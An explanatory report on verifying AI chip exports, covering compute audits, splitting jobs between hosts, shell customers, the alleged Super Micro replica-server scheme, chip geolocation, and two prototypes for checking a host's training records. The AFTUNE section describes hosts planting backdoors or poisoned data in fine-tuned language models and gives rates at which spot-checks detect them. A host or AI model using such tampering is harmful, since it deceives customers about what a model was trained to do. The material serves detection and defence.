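Licences and identity checks establish who may rent chips, but someone has to add up the host's records to find out how much computation a customer has used. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose a "compute provisioning audit" for this in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. They wrote before the November rule and had a different rule in mind, under which a foreign host that buys American chips could sell only a limited amount of computation to any customer outside the US.

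The host would first gather its billing or usage records and its allocation logs, which show which accelerators (AI chips) it assigned to each customer and when. It would add any measurements it has of how hard the chips worked or how much power they drew. It would then calculate the computation in each job, add up the jobs for each customer and compare the result with the total accelerator-hours it had billed. Twice a year, it would submit the totals and supporting records to BIS or a BIS-accredited auditor.

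The host does all the counting, so the quality of the audit depends on what BIS or the auditor does with the host's submission. The host also issues the bills, so a reviewer would learn more from large customers' copies of their invoices than from the host's own comparison of its count with billed hours. Avellar and Grunewald want to use private auditors because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, but BIS currently has no system for accrediting them.

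A 90-day training job that a customer starts on January 1 will finish around the end of March, and the host's report for the half-year will arrive in July at the earliest. By then, the audit can support a penalty or the refusal of the host's next chip order, but it cannot stop the job. Under the 2024 draft, a provider would have had 15 days to report.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the audit's maturity as "Novel" because nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls. They rate its effectiveness as "Medium", meaning it gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could evade it. They classify the access it requires as "Relatively Invasive", meaning limited or remote access to the host's systems. They based these ratings on judgement rather than tests. "Medium" seems fair when an honest host is reporting on a dishonest customer, but too high when the host itself wants to hide the customer.

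### The calculation

The formula multiplies four numbers:

computation (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

Peak FLOP per second is the most operations an accelerator can perform in a second. Utilisation is the share of that peak it achieves in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, and runs them at 40% utilisation for 90 days. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is

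10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 × 10,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The bill gives the number of accelerators and the hours, and the manufacturer publishes the peak speed. Utilisation is the least certain number. If a host cannot measure it, Avellar and Grunewald would let the host estimate it from power consumption or use a standard assumption. For a customer near a legal threshold, that assumption can determine whether the estimate exceeds the threshold. A customer with 4,000 of these accelerators for 90 days would use 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 1.2 × 10^25 at 40%. If the law requires a report above 10^25 FLOP, the customer's use would have to be reported only at the 40% assumption.

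Measured utilization can also overstate a customer's computation, because common monitoring software reports the share of time in which a chip was doing any work. A chip can be busy 95% of the time and still perform only 40% of the operations it could have. A host that put 95% into the formula would report 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP for the 10,000-accelerator job, more than twice the true figure. The chip's peak speed is uncertain too, because many accelerators run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the bill does not show which format the customer used.

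A cautious regulator could assume 100% utilisation, which gives an upper limit for a given number format. But the regulator would then count anyone who rented about 1,300 of these accelerators for 90 days as having exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Many of these customers would have done less than half that much computation and would have to prove it.

The total also includes serving. A company that rents 10,000 accelerators to answer chatbot users' questions has the same total, 3.1 × 10^25, as one that uses them to train a model at the same utilisation. This does not matter if the law limits how much computation a host may sell to a customer for any purpose, as in Avellar and Grunewald's example. But if the law applies only to training, as in the 2024 draft, a host would have to classify each job as well as measure it. Training has become harder to distinguish from serving because, in reinforcement learning,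 a model writes huge numbers of practice answers and learns from the scores they receive. While it writes them, the hardware does much the same work as when it serves customers.

The November rule limits speed instead of total computation, so a host does not need to know utilisation and only has to count the chips available to restricted companies. But a customer can still increase its total computation by running the chips for longer. At 40% utilisation, 750 accelerators with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second would complete about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days and 9.5 × 10^24 in a year.

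### Splitting the job between hosts

If the customer divides the 10,000-accelerator job equally among four hosts, each host rents out 2,500 accelerators and correctly records about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 threshold.

| Number of hosts | Accelerators at each | FLOP in each host's records | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 3 | 3,333 | 1.04 × 10^25 | Yes, barely |
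| 4 | 2,500 | 7.8 × 10^24 | No |
| 32 | About 313 | 9.7 × 10^23 | No |

To find the job, someone has to know that the four accounts belong to the same customer and add their figures together. Each host normally has its own account numbers, so one might list the customer as account 88172, another under the name of a subsidiary and a third under the name of a reseller. A shared customer identifier, used by every host and tied to a verified owner, would let BIS or an auditor match the accounts. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that the audit would probably need a platform for hosts to share information. They compare it to the US system in which banks share warning signs of fraud that no single bank would recognise.

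A shared identifier helps only if the hosts submit their figures. If each host reported only customers above 10^25 FLOP, none of the four would report this customer, and the auditor would have no figures to add up. The reporting threshold therefore has to be much lower than the threshold that triggers action. If hosts reported every customer above 10^24 FLOP, this customer would have to spread the job over 32 hosts to avoid being reported. Hosts would also report more ordinary customers, since about 320 of these accelerators at 40% utilisation would reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days.

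The auditor also has to add up figures across reporting periods. A job on 5,000 accelerators from mid-May to mid-August totals about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but only about half of that falls in each half-year.

Splitting a job creates technical problems for the customer. If all four hosts train the model at the same time, their machines have to keep exchanging model updates, and slow connections between sites can leave chips idle. This traffic might also alert the hosts. The customer can avoid most of it by using one host after another, with all 10,000 accelerators for 22.5 days at each. Then only a saved copy of the model has to move between hosts, three times in all, and the total at each host is still 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

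The November rule partly addresses this problem by applying its threshold to "linked data centers" as a group, meaning sites connected so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between two connected buildings. But the threshold applies to each data centre or linked group rather than to a customer's total across operators, so a Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of four unrelated operators might stay below it at every one.

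### Shell customers

A customer can also split a job without changing hosts. If it set up five companies that each rented 2,000 accelerators from the same host, the host's records would show about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP for each company. Welch and Fist observe that anyone who can afford a frontier training run can also afford shell companies, false identity documents and disguised internet addresses. Registering five companies would add almost nothing to the cost of the 10,000-accelerator job, which would be $43 million at an assumed price of $2 per accelerator-hour.

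The shared identifier would therefore have to refer to the ultimate owner, who may be hard to find. Under the 2024 draft, five partners with 20% each would all have fallen below the ownership threshold, so a provider would have had to identify the owner by who controlled the company. Avellar and Grunewald recommend commercial software that searches corporate filings for links to restricted companies, but they warn that it can miss sophisticated actors if its data is incomplete or out of date.

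Other records can connect shell companies that have no visible owner in common. The companies may pay from the same bank account or log in from the same IP addresses, and the draft would have required providers to record both. If the five are training one model at the same time, their clusters also have to exchange data. A host that sees heavy, regular traffic between them has good reason to ask about it, even if their ownership documents show no connection.

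### Accounting for every chip

The audit described so far starts from customers, so it can miss any customer the host left out of its records. Compute accounting starts from the chips instead. The auditor works out how much capacity a facility had in a period, then checks whether recorded jobs, repairs and idle time account for all of it.

A facility with 12,000 accelerators has 12,000 × 24 × 90 = 25.92 million chip-hours in 90 days. The 10,000-accelerator job accounts for 21.6 million of them. Suppose that job and the facility's other records together explain 90% of the total. The remaining 10% is about 2.59 million chip-hours, the equivalent of 1,200 accelerators for the whole period. At 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, it could hold

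2,592,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

The gap is too small to hide a job of 10^25 FLOP at this facility alone, since it could hold only about 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP at 100% utilisation. At 40% utilisation, it could still hide nearly half of one of the four shares in the earlier example. To rule out a hidden job of 10^24 FLOP, the records would have to account for more than 97% of the chip-hours.

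The same percentage gap is far more serious at a larger facility. At one with 100,000 accelerators, a 10% gap is 21.6 million chip-hours, enough for the entire 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP job. An auditor should therefore set the permitted gap in chip-hours rather than as a percentage.

Most gaps will have innocent causes, such as chips that broke down, waited between jobs or ran the host's own tests. Power readings help check these explanations because an idle accelerator draws much less electricity than a busy one. If the host says 1,200 accelerators were idle for three months, but the electricity supplier's meter shows the building running near full power throughout, the explanation is probably false.

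A careful host could avoid leaving a gap by adding the hidden job's hours to other customers' entries. Spread over 200 customers, 2.59 million chip-hours come to about 13,000 each. The records would account for 100% of the capacity and still be false. To detect this, the auditor would have to ask some of the customers how many hours they had bought. If a company paid for 50,000 hours and the host's log lists 63,000, the company can show that the log is wrong.

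The calculation also assumes that the facility has 12,000 accelerators. Export filings held by BIS show how many chips suppliers have shipped, but not how many are in a particular building today. Avellar and Grunewald note that the ordinary record-keeping rules do not require data centres to keep inventory logs. One programme, for data centres that BIS had approved in advance, did require logs and twice-yearly reports, but the November rule abolished it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An inspector can count the machines in person, though US prosecutors allege that smugglers have used replica servers to defeat such counts.

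Undeclared sites are a more basic weakness, because an auditor could account for every chip-hour at every listed facility and learn nothing about an unlisted one. Avellar and Grunewald cite a precedent from nuclear inspections. In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on routine inspections of particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. It later began to assess everything it knew about a country's nuclear capabilities. A similar approach for chips would compare all the accelerators that suppliers have shipped to a country with all those in its declared data centres, though neither total would include smuggled chips.

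### Objections on privacy and cost

A customer may not want its host to know much about a training job, because the host is often a competitor. Welch and Fist give the example of a French AI laboratory that rents machines from a US cloud company. The 2024 draft would have required the US company to collect and report information about the laboratory's training practices, including the type of accelerator it used. Sharing figures between hosts would make the problem worse, because a rival could learn that the laboratory had just tripled its computation.

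The formula requires much less information than the draft did. It uses allocation, billing and utilisation data, most of which the host already has, and none of the customer's code or training data. Hosts also do not need to see one another's figures, because each could send its totals, under the shared identifier, to BIS or an auditor to add up. This would protect customers from competitors, but not from the government or from a leak at the auditor, which would hold a list of the world's largest AI jobs. Avellar and Grunewald would limit the audit to customers above a certain size in places where the risk of prohibited use is high.

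Welch and Fist suggest trusted execution environments as a privacy safeguard. These environments, or accelerators that sign records of their own work, would be most useful for establishing what billing data doesn't show, such as whether a job was training.

The identity checks would affect far more customers than the FLOP count. BIS estimated in 2024 that its draft would apply to between 25 and 1,837 companies, depending on how many telecommunications resellers also sold cloud services. It expected each check on a new foreign customer to take about 20 minutes and cost $39, for a total of $78,000 to $71.5 million a year. Even the higher figure assumed only 1,000 new accounts per company. At $39 per check, a large provider that opened a million foreign accounts in a year would spend $39 million unless it automated the work.

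The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the draft's definition of a cloud service had no coherent scope and that BIS had not explained what would count as an adequate programme. It also said that the definition of a provider did not account for which companies can get information about customers. The complaint about scope is partly justified, because BIS intended its definition to include services that speed up the delivery of web pages and services that look up internet addresses, neither of which anyone would use to train a model. BIS had tried to reduce the burden by letting providers design their own checks, copy another provider's programme or apply for an exemption.

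Counting FLOP for the largest customers should cost much less in total because there are few of them. Heim and colleagues would limit their scheme to jobs that cost tens of millions of dollars or more, and the host already prepares a detailed bill for each. The expensive part would be creating the identifiers, the platform for combining figures and the auditors.

Some companies told BIS that customers would move to foreign providers to avoid the threat of being cut off. If customers did move, their records would go with them, and the US government would know less about them. Welch and Fist accept part of this argument. They write that when a customer could easily switch to a foreign provider, it may be better to let the customer stay with an American one, which can at least observe what the customer does.

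## Replica servers shown to inspectors: the Super Micro indictment

An audit of a facility's computation assumes that the chips are at their recorded location. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with defeating checks on where servers were by filling warehouse space with non-working copies of servers that had already gone to China. All three had ties to Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's AI chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

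### The alleged route to China

The servers contained advanced Nvidia chips that require a US licence to export to China. In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that Liaw and Chang evaded this requirement by having a company in Southeast Asia, identified only as "Company-1", order the servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the US, shipped them to its site in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. To get the orders approved inside Super Micro, the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false documents that named Company-1 as the end user.

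Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The prosecutors' most specific figure for servers that went to China is at least $510 million, all sent between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports, however, often give the $2.5 billion total as the value of the diverted goods.

### One guilty plea and no verdict

The indictment charged each man with conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that he admitted four counts, the fourth being conspiracy to obstruct justice. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors and that his sentencing is set for September 2027.

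Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Chang was a fugitive in March and had not appeared in court by October. Neither man seems to have stood trial by December 2026.

Sun's plea establishes his guilt on those four counts, but not Liaw's or Chang's. It does not confirm every detail in the indictment, so the prosecutors' account of the inspections remains an allegation.

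Super Micro is not a defendant, as the company noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). In August it said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. That statement does not cover Liaw, who had resigned from the board.

### How the checks failed

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. A phone call to the supposed landlord could have exposed a false lease, if the landlord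 was honest.

The defendants allegedly staged thousands of replica servers for Super Micro's auditors, including at a warehouse that the company audited in August 2025. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI* (Scannell, 2026) reports that one auditor was enjoying entertainment paid for by Company-1 instead of inspecting the replicas in person, and that Sun supplied photos and videos of the servers.

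Before the Commerce Department's own inspection in December 2025, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same replicas, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked the replicas in Super Micro's boxes. Sun then allegedly made false statements to the Commerce officer. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one of the defendants posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

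An inspector who read the stickers, followed the guides around the warehouse and believed they were who they claimed to be would have seen only what the defendants had prepared. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the staging fooled the Commerce officer. Prosecutors describe it only as "an attempt to pass" the inspection.

An auditor who found the servers still boxed in a rented warehouse had reason to be suspicious and could have asked why they weren't in use. AI servers lose value as newer chips come out, so a company that spends $2.5 billion on them would normally want them running as soon as possible.

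Prosecutors have not said publicly what first exposed the scheme. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and the broker preparing the replicas, and investigators have encrypted messages about where in China to send servers and how to deceive the compliance team. But investigators may have obtained the footage and messages only after they became suspicious.

Super Micro says it helped the authorities in a separate case in Taiwan, where prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026, including two of its former employees. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 servers reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, 16 directly and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Company staff had to visit the customer if an order exceeded eight high-end servers, so the Japanese shipment was as large as a single order could be without a visit. This may be a coincidence,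 but a seller can close the loophole by adding up each customer's orders over time.

### Checking the guides and the machines

Avellar and Grunewald recommend that a company submit the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors, and that the inspectors check them on arrival. This would catch an unlisted stranger but not an impostor the company had listed. To catch the impostor, an inspector would also have to call the law firm on a number the company had not supplied. Neither step helps if the company has won over the auditor, a risk that depends largely on who chooses and pays auditors.

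Inspectors should also look for signs that someone has moved the stickers, and test whether the equipment works, since a replica will not start. If every server in the warehouse is a replica, trying to switch on one exposes the fraud. If only a tenth are replicas, an inspector who tests 29 servers chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one replica, since 1 − 0.9^29 ≈ 0.95. Inspectors have to choose the servers themselves, or their guides will lead them to working machines.

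The test is harder in a warehouse than in a data centre. A server with eight of these chips can draw about 10 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary wall socket supplies, so inspectors might have to take their sample elsewhere to test it. Starting a server also does not show that it is the one on the export record, because a smuggler could put the stickers on older working machines. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest checking a powered-on chip's identity cryptographically. Each advanced chip contains a unique secret key that it can use to sign a reply, and copying the sticker does not copy that key.

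Video inspection is cheaper. Inspectors can watch through fixed cameras, or tell an employee with a camera where to go and which rack to open. The employee can show that the picture is live by holding up a code the inspectors have just supplied. The camera can also contain a digital certificate that identifies it as the source of the footage.

These precautions protect against recorded or AI-generated video, but a live video of Company-1's warehouse would still have shown convincing boxes and labels. To detect the replicas, the inspector would have needed someone to start a server on camera. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of on-site inspection as "High" and video as "Medium". The Super Micro case suggests that a site visit deserves the higher rating only if the inspectors test the machines.

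### Asking for a chip back

With random return requests, inspectors would not have to travel to the chips. BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a register of exported chips and give each owner a short deadline, such as 24 to 48 hours, to send the chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check the chip and return it.

The deadline makes it harder to bring a chip back from another country in time. BIS could also require an established carrier, such as FedEx or DHL, so that the owner could not easily hide where the parcel was sent from. A flight from southern China to Malaysia takes only about four hours, so a smuggler with a cooperative customer might still return one or two chips in time. Returning dozens at once would be much harder, because someone would have to remove each chip from a particular server in China and get it past customs.

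A few requests can reveal a large diversion. If a company has sent a fifth of its chips abroad, 14 requests have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. One or two would probably be enough for a company like Company-1, which had allegedly shipped out most of what an audit was meant to find. The method also works for chips that are still in boxes. But an owner could send in a replica or another chip with the right serial number, so embassy staff would need the equipment and training to test what arrives.

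Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption for honest owners, because data centres already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, an owner of 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year, so 14 requests would add roughly a third to that number. BIS could reduce the disruption by lending replacement chips.

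The larger obstacle is that BIS would have to create the register. To include chips that foreign companies resell, BIS would need those companies and their governments to cooperate. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting with a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

### Estimating location from signal delay

Another method estimates where a chip is from how quickly it answers a message. A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs its answer with its secret key, so another machine cannot answer for it. The landmark server measures the round-trip time.

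Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip can be no farther away than

5 ms × 200 km/ms = 1,000 km.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is roughly 2,000 km away, so a signal through fibre would need at least 20 milliseconds for the round trip. A reply in 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland.

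A slow response is much less informative than a fast one. After 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 km, an area that includes Malaysia and much of China. The delay may come from distance, a slow connection, or a detour the owner added to make the location uncertain. A regulator would therefore have to treat a slow response as a reason for a closer check, not as proof of smuggling.

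Owners can also try to make a distant chip look close. Ordinary signals cover less than the fibre limit of 200 km per millisecond, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays. If a regulator allows for this by assuming an average of 100 km per millisecond, a 20-millisecond answer would suggest a distance of 1,000 km, but a smuggler with a fast, direct private line could produce it from nearly 2,000 km away. Using the full 200 km per millisecond prevents this, although it leaves a larger area in which the chip could be. Radio signals travel faster than signals in fibre, at close to 300 km per millisecond, so over a direct radio link the limit for a 10-millisecond answer would be about 1,500 km.

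Precision matters most near a border. If a landmark is 150 km from China, an answer through fibre has to arrive within 1.5 milliseconds to show that the chip is on the landmark's side of the border. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend a dense network of landmarks near countries where the risk of diversion is high, and a register of where each chip should be. The landmarks also need protection, since anyone who controls one can falsify its measurements.

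The cost would be low for companies that sell billions of dollars' worth of chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the on-chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark network. Developers have built a basic version for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is working on its own, reportedly starting with its newer Blackwell chips. The Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location check on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

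The method would not have located Company-1's servers while they were in transit or supposedly in boxes, because a chip must be switched on and connected to a network to respond. But if BIS had required every chip to respond within, say, 90 days of delivery, thousands of missing responses would have signaled a problem without anyone visiting the warehouse.

### When the chips are there but the customer is in doubt

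A data centre can pass all of these checks and still serve a prohibited customer. For example, in the investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, the identity of remote customers is in doubt, so inspecting the machines cannot show whether the company did anything wrong. The investigation itself does not establish wrongdoing either.

Suppose a cloud company keeps 10,000 chips in Malaysia. The serial numbers match the export records, a random sample starts up, and every chip responds to a landmark server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds. The company can truthfully say it has not moved any of them. But a business in Shenzhen could still be using all of them over the internet, through an account in the name of a Malaysian subsidiary, and the machines would look the same to an inspector.

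Timing the customer's connection would not establish where the customer is either, because the business in Shenzhen could rent a small server in Singapore and route its messages through it. An investigator would have to find out who signed the contract, who paid and who ultimately owns the subsidiary, using the kind of records that customer identification rules require. If the cloud company never collected those records, the investigator would have to ask the customer or the banks that handled the payments.

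## Two prototypes for checking a host's training records

An inspector can confirm that every chip is in place without knowing what the chips computed. To learn that, an outsider needs the host's records, which the host can usually rewrite. Two prototypes make the records harder to rewrite. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a locked-down platform that trains a model and signs a list of what went into it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, which has a host commit to a record of its work during training so that the customer can later have parts of that work repeated. Both build on a few older cryptographic techniques.

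### Hashes, trees and signed summaries

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. So someone who kept only the hash of a dataset can tell whether a file that a host produces a year later is the same dataset.

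A log may have millions of entries, and a hash tree reduces them all to a single hash. Suppose a host's log has eight entries, one for each training job. The host hashes the entries to get h₁ to h₈, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so that h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂). It repeats this with the results until one hash, the root, is left:

root = H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈)

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the host gives an auditor the entry and the hashes h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The auditor hashes the entry to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂ to get h₁₂₃₄, and combines that with h₅₆₇₈. If the result equals the root, the entry is in the log, and the auditor did not need to see the other seven entries. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, and 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

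The host then signs the root and the date with a private key and gives this summary to outsiders, who can check the signature with the matching public key. Suppose entry 3 lists a job as using 10,000 chips, and an auditor keeps the signed root from March. In June, the host changes the entry to 1,000 chips. That changes h₃, h₃₄, h₁₂₃₄ and the root. The host cannot find three hashes that lead from the altered entry to the March root, and it cannot deny having issued that root, because the auditor has its signature.

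The root also changes when an honest host adds entries to the log. If the log grows from eight entries to sixteen, the old root becomes the hash of the new tree's left half. The host can show that it only added entries by supplying the hash of the right half, which should combine with the old root to give the new one. A host that had deleted or rewritten an old entry would fail this test.

A hash tree makes changes to the log detectable only once someone other than the host has a root, the hash that summarizes the log. If the host changes an entry before then, no trace remains. A host could also keep two versions of its log and sign a different root for each audience, which a regulator and a customer would discover only if they compared their copies. Nor can a hash tree show that an entry was true when the host wrote it.

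### Remote attestation

A signed log does not show which software produced it, but remote attestation can if the software ran in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the protected part of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. When a TEE loads a program, the processor hashes it. To check the program, an outsider sends a random number, and the processor signs the hash and the number together with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Including the number prevents the host from reusing an old signed statement. The outsider then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the expected program.

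A match means a genuine chip loaded that exact program, but the program may still have bugs, and the host may have fed it false data. The outsider also has to know which hash to expect. Cai and colleagues point out that this requires open-source software and some way to publish or verify the hashes of the model's weights.

### AIBoMGen: a signed inventory from a locked-down platform

AIBoMGen is meant to catch dishonest developers, such as one that trains on one dataset and documents another. Developers usually write a model's documentation by hand, and buyers have to trust it. With AIBoMGen, the platform that trains the model produces the documentation instead.

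An engineer submits a model, a dataset and settings such as the number of passes through the data. The engineer cannot submit training code, because code running on the platform could falsify the record. A scheduler assigns the job to a worker, which downloads the files into an isolated software container and trains the model there. The worker records the settings, the software environment and the resources used. It hashes the inputs and outputs, lists the hashes in an attestation file and signs that file. It then writes the bill of materials, an inventory in a standard machine-readable format that refers to the attestation. It signs this inventory too and uploads everything to storage that only the platform can write to.

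Suppose a hospital buys a model that a developer says it trained on a licensed set of X-rays. The hospital can upload the bill of materials to the platform, which checks its format, its signature and the attestation. The hospital can then submit its copy of the model, whose hash will differ from the one on record if the developer delivered a different model. The platform can also rehash all the stored files from the job to see whether anyone has changed them. A cautious hospital would check the signature and hashes on its own computer with the platform's public key, because otherwise it would be relying on the platform to check its own records.

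Vandendriessche and colleagues tested AIBoMGen on a single computer with a consumer graphics card. The platform handles only models that classify or predict from tables and images, so the tests did not include a language model. Producing the bill of materials took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes, and the file was tiny compared with the model and data. Hashing a large language model and its training data would take longer, but probably still very little time compared with weeks of training.

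The platform detected unauthorised changes to all the files it had recorded. It also limits what a malicious file can do. For example, some model files can contain code that runs when they are opened, so workers load models in a restricted mode inside containers with few privileges. An attacker who broke out of the container could still corrupt the record. AIBoMGen does not check the quality of the data. If the developer submits a valid file of biased or poisoned examples, the bill of materials will accurately identify that file and the buyer will see nothing wrong.

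AIBoMGen still requires trust in the platform, which signs everything with a single key. The operator, or anyone who steals the key, can sign false records, so AIBoMGen would be little help against a host that colludes with a developer. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform. They also propose using public transparency tools in future, which would make it harder for the operator to replace a published record, but no harder to sign a false one.

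The ban on outside code is a serious limitation for large developers, which write their own training software and change it often. Running that software in a TEE might eventually let them use the platform without being able to alter its records.

### AFTUNE: repeating parts of the work

AFTUNE is a prototype for checking fine-tuning done by a host that may be dishonest. In fine-tuning, a provider trains an existing model further on a customer's examples. Providers of proprietary models often do not let the customer see the resulting weights, so the customer cannot easily tell whether the provider did all the training it charged for, started from a cheaper model or planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. Jin and colleagues assume that the provider controls everything outside the TEE and knows exactly how AFTUNE works.

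The provider must publish a hash of the original model before it agrees to any particular job, and the customer must hash its own training data in advance.

A neural network passes data through a series of layers, and training adjusts the numbers in those layers in many small steps. AFTUNE divides this work into blocks, such as four layers for eight steps. During training, the host stores the numbers at the edges of each block and sends the customer only their hashes.

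After training, the customer picks some blocks to check. A TEE at the host loads the saved numbers for a block, confirms that they match the hashes, repeats the computation and compares the results. The customer learns only whether the block passed, so the weights stay secret. The host has to send its hashes before it knows which blocks the customer will pick, because otherwise it could compute only those blocks honestly.

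The customer can use an untrusted host's hashes because the output of each block is the input of the next. The full set of blocks therefore forms a chain from the original model and the customer's data to the finished model. If the host falsifies part of the chain, at least one block will fail when the TEE repeats it.

Jin and colleagues tested two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, and two image models. The table gives the cost of training each model on 2,048 examples with one of the block sizes they tried.

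| Model | Training without AFTUNE | With AFTUNE | Storage | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 114.9 s | 134.9 s (+17%) | 206 GB | 77.5 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 s | 76.1 s (+21%) | 146 GB | 48.2 s |
| DINOv2-Giant (images) | 24.1 s | 34.8 s (+44%) | 19 GB | 25.6 s |
| ViT-Large (images) | 6.8 s | 8.9 s (+31%) | 2.9 GB | 15.3 s |

Training ViT-Large entirely inside a TEE took 211 seconds, about 31 times as long as normal. The other three models did not fit in the TEE's 16 GB of memory. The times in the table are for a simple training method. With AdamW, a widely used method that has to save more numbers, the extra time for Llama rose from 21% to 33%.

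Suppose a customer pays for three passes through 100,000 examples, but the host makes only one pass through 50,000. The host has done a sixth of the work and has to make up the other five-sixths of the record. The probability that three random checks would all miss the made-up blocks is (1/6)³, so the customer has a 99.5% chance of catching the host. At the rates measured for Llama, an honest job of this size would take about 3.1 hours instead of 2.6, and the three checks would take just over three minutes. The host would have to store about 21 terabytes.

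Smaller changes are much harder to catch. Jin and colleagues calculated the following chances for Llama, assuming the host concentrates its changes in as few blocks as possible.

| What the host does | Share of blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half the training steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Poisons 10% of the training examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
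| Poisons 10% of the training examples | 10%, all where the data enters the model | 97.8% |
| Replaces all the model's layers at one step | 20%, at random | 87.3% |
| Alters 10% of the model's parameters at one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

A customer mainly worried about poisoned data can do well by checking only the blocks where data enters, about an eighth of the total. A customer who fears a backdoor hidden in a few layers might have to check every block.

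A backdoor should show up if the customer checks a block it affects. The researchers planted backdoors in four layers of Llama by two published methods, and in both cases the two affected blocks gave results far from the correct ones. The size of the difference matters because the TEE cannot require an exact match. Different processors round numbers differently, so AFTUNE has to permit small errors, and a host might try to hide a change within them. In training, useful changes to the weights were far larger than the rounding errors.

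AFTUNE leaves the customer dependent on the TEE and on the host's storage. If the host deletes the saved numbers, the customer can use the hashes to prove that the numbers existed but not to restore them, so the contract should specify how long the host must keep them. The host also sees the training data, because the training happens outside the TEE. AFTUNE can show that the host did the work correctly, but it can't show whether the host kept a copy of the customer's examples.

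### Forged proofs of training

AFTUNE resembles proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021. Under their proposal, a developer would save intermediate versions of a model, along with the data and settings used between them. A verifier would then repeat the training between some of these versions and check that the results were close to the saved ones. They expected forging a record to take at least as much work as honest training.

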